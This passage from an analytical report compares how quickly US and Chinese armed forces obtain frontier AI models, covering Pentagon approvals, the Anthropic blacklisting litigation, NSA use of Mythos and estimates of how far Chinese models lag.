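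3. While the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

Much of this work comes with adding a new supplier, so an update should need less of it. Google was already on the platform when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI still had to be added. That would explain most of the difference between Google's two months and OpenAI's six. GPT-5.6 Terra is therefore a fairer test of the 30-day rule than the first version of ChatGPT Mil.

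Google uses software to separate government customers from others on its ordinary commercial cloud, whereas some competitors build physically separate data centres for them. Dahut offered this as another explanation, saying it gets Google's products approved faster. She was promoting Google at its own conference, but the dates are at least consistent with her claim.

### Classified networks

Planning a real operation or analysing intercepted messages usually requires a classified network, where a model approved only for Impact Level 5 cannot be used. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Level 7 covers more tightly restricted data.

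On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to bring AI to both levels. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* lists eight companies: SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. Some are frontier labs, and others mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Anthropic, the first AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, was not included because of its dispute with the department.

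Like contract awards, these agreements are weaker evidence than delivery that US forces have the models. Federal News Network reported that it was unclear when the models would be available. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, wanted to extend GenAI.mil itself to levels 6 and 7 and expected more models on the platform "within the next few months".

Accounts differ on what happened next. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil already hosted tools from seven of the eight companies at levels 6 and 7 by early July, but it also quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that the department was still "looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook the May agreements for working systems. At the end of August, Military Times (2026) still described GenAI.mil as a platform for unclassified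 work and said the department was developing and testing classified AI separately.

None of these accounts gives the date when a particular model from the May agreements went into use on a classified network, so the access lag for those models cannot be calculated. The two-month figure for Gemini is not a substitute.

Stanley also said that getting an authorisation to operate can take up to two years, by which time the software or model may be out of date. Two years is about 24 times the limit in Hegseth's memo, but Stanley was describing software approvals in general. ChatGPT Mil was approved in under seven months, though it had the attention of senior officials and needed approval only for unclassified data. The department is now testing AI agents that write some of the compliance documents.

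If approval did take two years, the 30-day rule would have very little effect on the networks concerned. An army can shorten the wait by approving a secure environment once and then admitting new versions after a lighter check. The memo's call for "rapid model updates" suggests this approach. But someone still has to test each new version, because it may not behave as well as the one before.

### Government access before release

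The US government can see some models before the public does. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". These are models whose ability to attack or defend computers passes a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

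A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", who may get the model before the public. For example, if a lab planned to give trusted partners a model on 1 October and release it publicly on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, 61 days before the public release.

The order rules out turning the review into a compulsory licence and sets conditions on confidentiality, use and disclosure for access. The full terms are not public. Forlini (2026) reported that companies met officials in Washington on 4 August to go over a draft, which the White House had no plans to publish. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that the document was expected to cover protection against leaks and theft by insiders.

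The order lets the government test a model, help choose its early users and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. It doesn't authorise ordinary military units, such as a fleet or an army corps, to use an unreleased model for operations or office work.

The NSA is a harder case because it belongs to the Defense Department and intercepts foreign communications, as the PLA bureau whose staff reportedly visited Zhipu is understood to do. NSA staff may have access to a model weeks before its release. If the agreed conditions let them use it for their own work as well as test it, the NSA's access lag would be negative. The order neither grants such use nor expressly forbids it, and the unpublished framework may settle the question.

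Early government review of a model does not ensure that ordinary Pentagon users get it quickly. For example, before launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June, OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it then limited the preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing in part that it keeps good tools from people who defend computer networks. Sixty-six days after the launch, the Pentagon's three million staff still did not have GPT-5.6 on GenAI.mil.

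Under separate agreements reached in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI will let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models* (2026). The centre looks for risks such as misuse and cyberattack, and doesn't supply models to the armed forces.

### What people do with GenAI.mil

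GenAI.mil spread quickly, reaching 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month, according to Dahut. The official count passed 1.7 million by the end of June, more than half the department's workforce. It was still "over 1.7 million" on 31 August, so growth had apparently slowed, unless the department was repeating an old figure.

Most of the reported work is administrative. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and includes a great deal of routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The department and its officials have offered several examples:

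- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, said he could have a yearly report to Congress drafted in five hours instead of 200, Fortune reported in June.
- A user at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database in three months, a job that would otherwise have taken several years.
- A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time to write statements of work from weeks to hours.
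- Nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps produced a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The department told Congress that this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

The exercise order is the example closest to fighting. It would be impressive if the order was as good as one written the usual way, but the department's claim covers only speed and staffing. A faster plan with a serious mistake could lose more time than it saved.

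Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. ChatGPT also needs a good connection and a lot of computing power, which a unit under fire may not have. In June the Pentagon launched a separate programme, Agent Network, for battle management and targeting. Some service members have doubted that GenAI.mil is a "military force multiplier" and compared it to ordinary commercial products, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard Of*.

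### Why user counts say little about military effect

The official totals are cumulative. The Department of War described an earlier figure of 1.6 million as the number of personnel who "have used" the platform, which would include people who logged in only once. Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in, and a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" had appeared on many of their screens.

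Activity figures suggest light use. CDO Magazine (2026) reported that the platform had processed more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by May 2026. That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week. Use is probably uneven, with a minority using it all day and a great many hardly using it at all.

The growth figures also depend on the starting point. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) reported Michael's claim that the department had just 80,000 AI users in December. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that an earlier Air Force chatbot, NIPRGPT, had reached 700,000 users before the service closed it that same month. Both numbers could be right if Michael counted active users and the Air Force counted everyone who had ever tried its tool. Use rose about twentyfold from Michael's figure but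 only a little more than doubled from the Air Force's.

Some of the growth also came from ruling out other platforms. The Navy made GenAI.mil the required generative-AI platform for sensitive unclassified work and told its commands, including the Marine Corps, to move to it by 30 April. This raises the count without necessarily adding new use of AI. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, nevertheless called the growth "organic".

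Even an accurate count of daily users would not distinguish a clerk filling in a travel form from a planner moving ammunition. Measuring military effect would require comparing how well and how quickly units with and without the tool complete the same task. In his memo, Hegseth orders the AI office to measure both usage and "mission impact". The public totals measure only usage, and they come from a network on which nobody may handle classified plans.

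## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Until 2026 the Pentagon relied on one company, Anthropic, for frontier AI on its classified networks. When Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using them, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". The Pentagon then spent about seven months moving its classified work to rival labs. Meanwhile, the NSA kept using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

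### What Anthropic supplied

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic worked with the software contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services, and Claude became the first frontier model on classified networks, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the rest of the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The two sides dispute little of it. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

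Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it and then run it themselves. Anthropic cannot see what users ask, and it cannot change the installed copy or shut it down. An update means installing a whole new model, which goes through the tests again. In practice the Pentagon was in much the same position as a PLA unit that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights, except that the Pentagon had agreed to terms of use.

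Those terms were already looser than the ones for ordinary customers, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human intervention. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, although a model's training can make it refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov.

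### The argument over two limits

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's best argument was that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

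The Pentagon's best argument was that elected leaders and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander cannot plan around a tool whose maker may object halfway through an operation. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If he is right, the objection is serious, because a unit under attack may not have time to call.

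Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog account of the later appeal, press reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The complaint is weaker evidence because Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

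### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump posted his order to all agencies, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

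The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

The government had several tools, and they fared differently in court:

| Tool | Effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
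| Ordinary choice of supplier | The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Nobody disputes its right to do this |
| Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings | All agencies stop using Claude, and military contractors cut every tie | Lin ruled both unlawful |
| Section 3252, a procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin set the designation aside |
| Supply-chain security act of 2018 | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them | Appeals court upheld it 2–1, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
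| Defense Production Act | Could direct Anthropic to supply the Pentagon | Hegseth threatened it but did not carry out the threat |

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to file in two courts under the two supply-chain laws. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk" of financial harm to one company against judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore stayed on the Pentagon's blacklist throughout.

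Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, and she found no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into installed models. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still argued that it could not trust the company. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had done so without first giving the company a fair hearing.

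On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic had said it could not alter an installed model. Katsas replied that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

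Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" in the law, she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that the next lab would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a narrower threat. Henderson's reading seems to fit the list of verbs better, but the phrase "any person" gives the majority real support, since the older law says "adversary".

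The different wording explains why the courts disagreed about supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and Anthropic had indeed campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment. Lin's best evidence against that explanation is that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Michael's memo complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

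Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's post would have done.

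On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties backed the petition. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

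### Could the Defense Production Act have forced the issue?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct some private production for national defence. Under its priority power, a company must accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Under its allocation power, the government can decide who gets materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

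How far these powers reach depends on what the Pentagon demands:

- A copy of a model that Anthropic already sells to the government. This is close to an ordinary priority order, and the Act probably covers it, weights included.
- The same model without the two bans. Here the Act's reach is doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic would call its usage policy such a term. The government could reply that the phrase is about things like price and delivery, or turn to the allocation power, which Congress worded more broadly.
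- A retrained Claude that does what the current one refuses to do. This is the weakest case. The same rules let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, and making engineers change what a model says would raise free speech objections.

An order for unreleased weights would fall somewhere between the first and last of these, because Anthropic could say it does not yet supply that model to anyone.

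These are interpretations of the text, and Hegseth never tested them. He chose exclusion instead, which punishes a lab but does not give the military its models. Lin thought the threat to compel supply undermined Hegseth's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security days before Hegseth called the company a danger. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, so the two positions are less contradictory than they look. But it is odd to want to compel a company to supply software if you really fear that the company will sabotage it.

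The Pentagon needed only permission to put the model already on its networks to the banned uses, because the bans were written terms, with no technical enforcement. For the next version, it would have needed Anthropic's engineers, and a reluctant lab could comply slowly or badly.

### What the break cost in access

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which put the deadline at about 1 September. On 10 September Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and forecast that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Palantir's Maven, a system for intelligence and battle management, had moved "months ago".

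Rival labs filled much of the gap. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break, and agreements covering classified networks brought in others in May. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The difference reflects GenAI.mil's missing features more than the models, because the official could not build agents there or connect it to an inbox.

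The lasting effect is that new Claude models are unavailable on most of the Pentagon's networks, with no end date. The Pentagon loses little when another company has the best model, but when Anthropic does, Pentagon staff must wait for a competitor to catch up. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an anonymous official said that the Pentagon had recently integrated a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. If that is typical, quick access to other labs' models makes up for part of the loss, but the official did not name the version or the network.

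In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now. Some had presumably already begun replacing Claude, but nobody has added up the cost.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had asked what the measures meant for them.

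### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, five weeks after the blacklisting, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA began deploying it in mid-April. The general public could not yet use Mythos, so the NSA had a negative access lag, meaning it got the model before the public did. This is stronger evidence of early access than anything public about the PLA and a Chinese lab, even though the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk at the time.

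In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Other work continued into August. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

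The NSA's exemption weakens the claim that Anthropic's models were too dangerous to keep. It fits the Pentagon's narrower argument somewhat better, since an agency can accept a risk in testing that it would not accept in a weapon. It also shows the government made exceptions when it thought no substitute was good enough.

### Would anyone hear of a Chinese refusal?

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government publicly punished the company for it. Anthropic won in one court and lost in another. A Chinese lab that did the same would have much less legal protection. Didi, Tencent and Alibaba have resisted official demands for data, but those disputes were with civilian regulators and did not involve giving the PLA a model.

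If a Chinese lab turned down the PLA, outsiders would probably not find out. The lab would gain nothing from publicly embarrassing the officials who control its licences, and secrecy rules on intelligence work might apply. The PLA unit could often download an older open-weight model instead, so the refusal would leave no visible gap. From abroad, labs that hand over everything, labs that quietly stall and labs that nobody has asked would all look much the same.

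The American record is unusually detailed because Anthropic sued. Its emails with Michael became evidence, and without them outsiders would know little about what either side had offered. Much less is public about how Google, OpenAI and xAI negotiated, and they may also have objected to some terms before they signed.

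## The Chinese and American cases compared

The PLA can keep using any open-weight model it has downloaded, whatever the developer later decides. American forces depend on contracts that either side can end. However, the best-documented case of a security agency getting a frontier lab's model before the public did is American.

| | PLA | American forces |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | No confirmed case, though the reported visits to Zhipu raise the possibility | The NSA began using Mythos before the public could |
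| Access lag | At most 40–61 days for DeepSeek's R1, in one hospital | About 2 months for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.4, on an unclassified platform |
| Depth of access | Full weights of published models, which integrators often install | Closed models on government networks, some made for national security work, with terms of use |
| Power to compel | Arguable for military intelligence in peacetime, much broader after mobilisation | Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use on Anthropic but did not |
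| Risk of losing a supplier | Low while labs publish weights | Real: most Pentagon networks no longer get new Claude models |
| Quality of evidence | Mostly requests, awards and companies' own claims | Court records and official announcements, with little on classified networks |

Chinese secrecy rules make the lack of a confirmed PLA case weaker evidence than the confirmed NSA case. The table also leaves out how good each country's models are.

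### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023 every model at the frontier of general ability has been American, according to Epoch AI, whose index combines the results of many tests into one score. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data run to December 2025.

The estimate is imprecise. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 144.6, with a margin of error from 141.0 to 147.2. The bottom of that range matches OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and the top is just below xAI's Grok 4, from July. On the same data, DeepSeek-V3.2 could have been about five to ten months behind.

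Newer estimates don't all compare the same things. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measures Chinese models against American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*) and has also tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). A second Epoch AI analysis and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compare open-weight models with closed ones from any country. That comes close to comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

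| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The national lag was probably shorter at the end of 2026 than its long-run average. But estimates for the first half of the year range from four to eight months, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of tests. CAISI uses some private tests, at least for cyber skills, and developers can't train their models for tests they have never seen. That may be one reason its estimates are higher.

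The lag could also grow again. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

Two widely quoted figures give the gap between American and Chinese models in scores, from which it is hard to tell how many months apart they are. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best scores rise by 0.5% a month, a 3% gap equals six months, but only two if they rise by 1.5% a month.

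### Zhipu's jump in cyber capability

The House Committee on Homeland Security claims that a six-month lag is no longer a safe assumption, based largely on one model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The committee cites an American developer, evidently Anthropic, which found GLM-5.3 about as good as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview at building complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in warning about it. The committee puts the two models five months apart, but the interval was closer to four. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) appeared on 14 August.

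Other sources confirm that the improvement was large. Zhipu's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training a lab does after the main run, and says the new model more than doubled the old one's results on exploitation tests. Japan's AI safety institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack six releases of Firefox, and the model turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*).

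It is less clear that GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in all cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview came out. Barry's index combines many cyber tests, while the Anthropic comparison covers building complete exploits, the skill in which GLM-5.3 gained most. The House committee is therefore probably right about exploit building, but its conclusion is too strong for cyber operations as a whole.

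British government testers have found a steadier pattern. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that a Moonshot model from October and an Anthropic model from June performed about equally well on three simulated networks. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

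### The sum for both armed forces

Each force's gap is the sum of its national, access and fielding lags. A reasonable range for China's national lag is from Raschka's three months to CAISI's eight. The PLA's access lag runs from zero, for a unit that downloads a model on the day of release, to two months for R1. America's national lag is zero. Its access lag runs from four days for a Gemini model, according to one anonymous official, to six months for GPT-5.4.

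Nobody has published the fielding lag of either force. The table assumes 1 to 12 months for both, purely for illustration.

| Months | PLA, low | PLA, high | US, low | US, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National lag | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Access lag | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Before fielding | 3 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fielding lag (assumed) | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Total gap | 4 | 22 | 1 | 18 |

The totals overlap so much mainly because the range assumed for the fielding lag is so wide. The subtotals before fielding are more useful. With a national lag of seven months and an access lag of two, the PLA can start fielding a given level of capability nine months after the world's best lab releases it. American forces got Gemini 3.1 Pro in two months. At that pace they can start seven months before the PLA, which would have to field models seven months faster to catch up.

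The PLA leads before fielding only if several conditions favour it. If China's national lag has fallen to three months, PLA units download models immediately, and the Pentagon takes six months, as it did with ChatGPT, the PLA leads by three months. If the Pentagon takes two months, the PLA is one month behind.

The sum leaves out the time the Pentagon must wait for a rival lab to catch up whenever Anthropic has the best model. It also assumes that each force gets its country's best model, but R1-70B was not China's best, and GPT-5.4 was no longer the best American model by the time it arrived. These access lags come from a hospital and an unclassified office platform, so the lags for command networks may be longer in both countries.

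### How much fusion could save

A perfect fusion policy would remove the PLA's access lag and its fielding lag, and would also give it each model as soon as the lab had finished it. The most it could save is therefore:

largest saving = access lag + fielding lag + time the lab holds the model before release

The gap that remains is the national lag minus that holding time.

Labs don't publish how long they hold finished models, but some delays between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights are known. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

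If the full holding time is one month, fusion could save the PLA 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 of the 4 months in the low case and 2 + 12 + 1 = 15 of the 22 in the high case. The PLA would still be two to seven months behind the best released American models, even if every unit started using each Chinese model on the day the lab finished it. A longer hold would make this remaining lag smaller, but American labs also hold models back and sometimes give their government early access.

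Most of the possible saving in the high case comes from fielding, which depends on servers, security approvals, training and budgets. A law that makes a lab hand over its weights does not affect these. Approving private integrators in advance, which fusion encourages, could help more.

Holding back a release also lets a developer give selected users early access. Axios reported that during GLM-5.3's two-week delay, Zhipu let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. If one of those partners also worked for the PLA, the PLA could have benefited from the model before the public did. The most recent reported visit to Zhipu by people linked to the PLA's Cyberspace Force was in the same month, August. That could easily be a coincidence, but the exact date and purpose of the visit would help show whether it was.

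### Four explanations of PLA adoption

Fusion is one of several possible reasons PLA units adopted Chinese models so quickly in 2025, and each reason implies different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion policy | The PLA gets models earlier or more fully than civilians | Private integrators with secrecy clearance; perhaps Zhipu | A military hospital that was no faster than civilian ones; military work with Llama and GPT-3.5 |
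| Open weights | The PLA uses what anyone can download, from any country | DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama | Distillation from closed American models |
| Ordinary contracting | Tenders, many small suppliers, delays and some fraud | CSET's award data; the ban on Shanxi 100 Trust | The rush within weeks of R1's release |
| Demand from the top | Sudden requests for a named model, with short deadlines | The DeepSeek requests of 2025; deadlines of three to six months | Published doubts from the PLA's own academies |

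The availability of open weights best explains the PLA's early access to leading models, because it accounts for the PLA's use of Llama as well as of Chinese models. Military-civil fusion and open weights both predict that the PLA will have access to any Chinese model that is free to download, so its use of DeepSeek doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. A completed purchase of a closed Zhipu model would be much better evidence for fusion, but nobody has shown that one took place.

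Free model weights still have to be installed, and ordinary contracting explains much of what happened after the download. But military-civil fusion also aims to bring in private suppliers, so the contract award data can support both the view that fusion brought in every private contractor and the view that the PLA was simply buying from a growing industry.

In the United States, Hegseth's push for GenAI.mil suggests that pressure from leaders can spread a tool quickly without anything like military-civil fusion. The evidence for such pressure in China is indirect. Civilian hospitals rushed to install DeepSeek in the same weeks as PLA units did, so some of those units may have been following a national trend rather than an order.

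Most likely, open weights made quick access possible, demand from leaders or the units themselves prompted the requests, and ordinary contractors did much of the installation. Military-civil fusion probably helped by having some of those contractors cleared and ready, but the case that it played a larger role depends mostly on what happened at Zhipu.

### If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights

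Some Chinese models are already closed. In September 2025 Alibaba released its flagship Qwen3-Max only as a service on its own servers. The model scores 145.28 on Epoch AI's index, against 145.26 for an open-weight Qwen model released two months earlier, so a PLA unit that could only use downloadable models lost almost nothing. It would lose more if labs withheld clearly better models. If China's best open-weight model were four months behind its best closed one, the unit would fall another four months behind.

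There are a few signs of movement in that direction. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that new licences require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate agreements. A licence wouldn't stop a PLA unit that already had the weights on a closed network, as Meta found with Llama, but it might worry a contractor who sells the product openly. The delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is another sign. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. If such delays lengthen as models get better at cyberattacks, the PLA will have more reason to ask for models before their release.

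Reported plans in Beijing would restrict overseas access to the most advanced models. If labs withheld the models from foreigners but offered the weights inside China, the PLA would keep its access while foreign companies and armies lost theirs.

The draft export controls of October 2026 are milder than that. They would control 23 AI technologies and cover deploying restricted models overseas, but exempt technology already public through open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Since the draft concerns exports, it wouldn't oblige a lab to give anything to the PLA. As written, it would probably still allow most open releases, though a stricter final version might not.

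The larger change would come if labs closed their best models to everyone, because the PLA would then have to negotiate for each one, as the Pentagon does. If each negotiation took two to six months, about as long as the Pentagon took with Gemini and ChatGPT, the PLA's gap before fielding would grow from 3–10 months to 5–14. If fusion then worked perfectly and the lab held each model for one month, the PLA could cut that gap to 2–7 months, a saving of three to seven. With open weights, perfect fusion saves only one to three months. Fusion would therefore matter much more to the PLA's access than it does now, and outsiders would have a better chance of learning whether it worked.

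### Is the PLA better at adopting AI?

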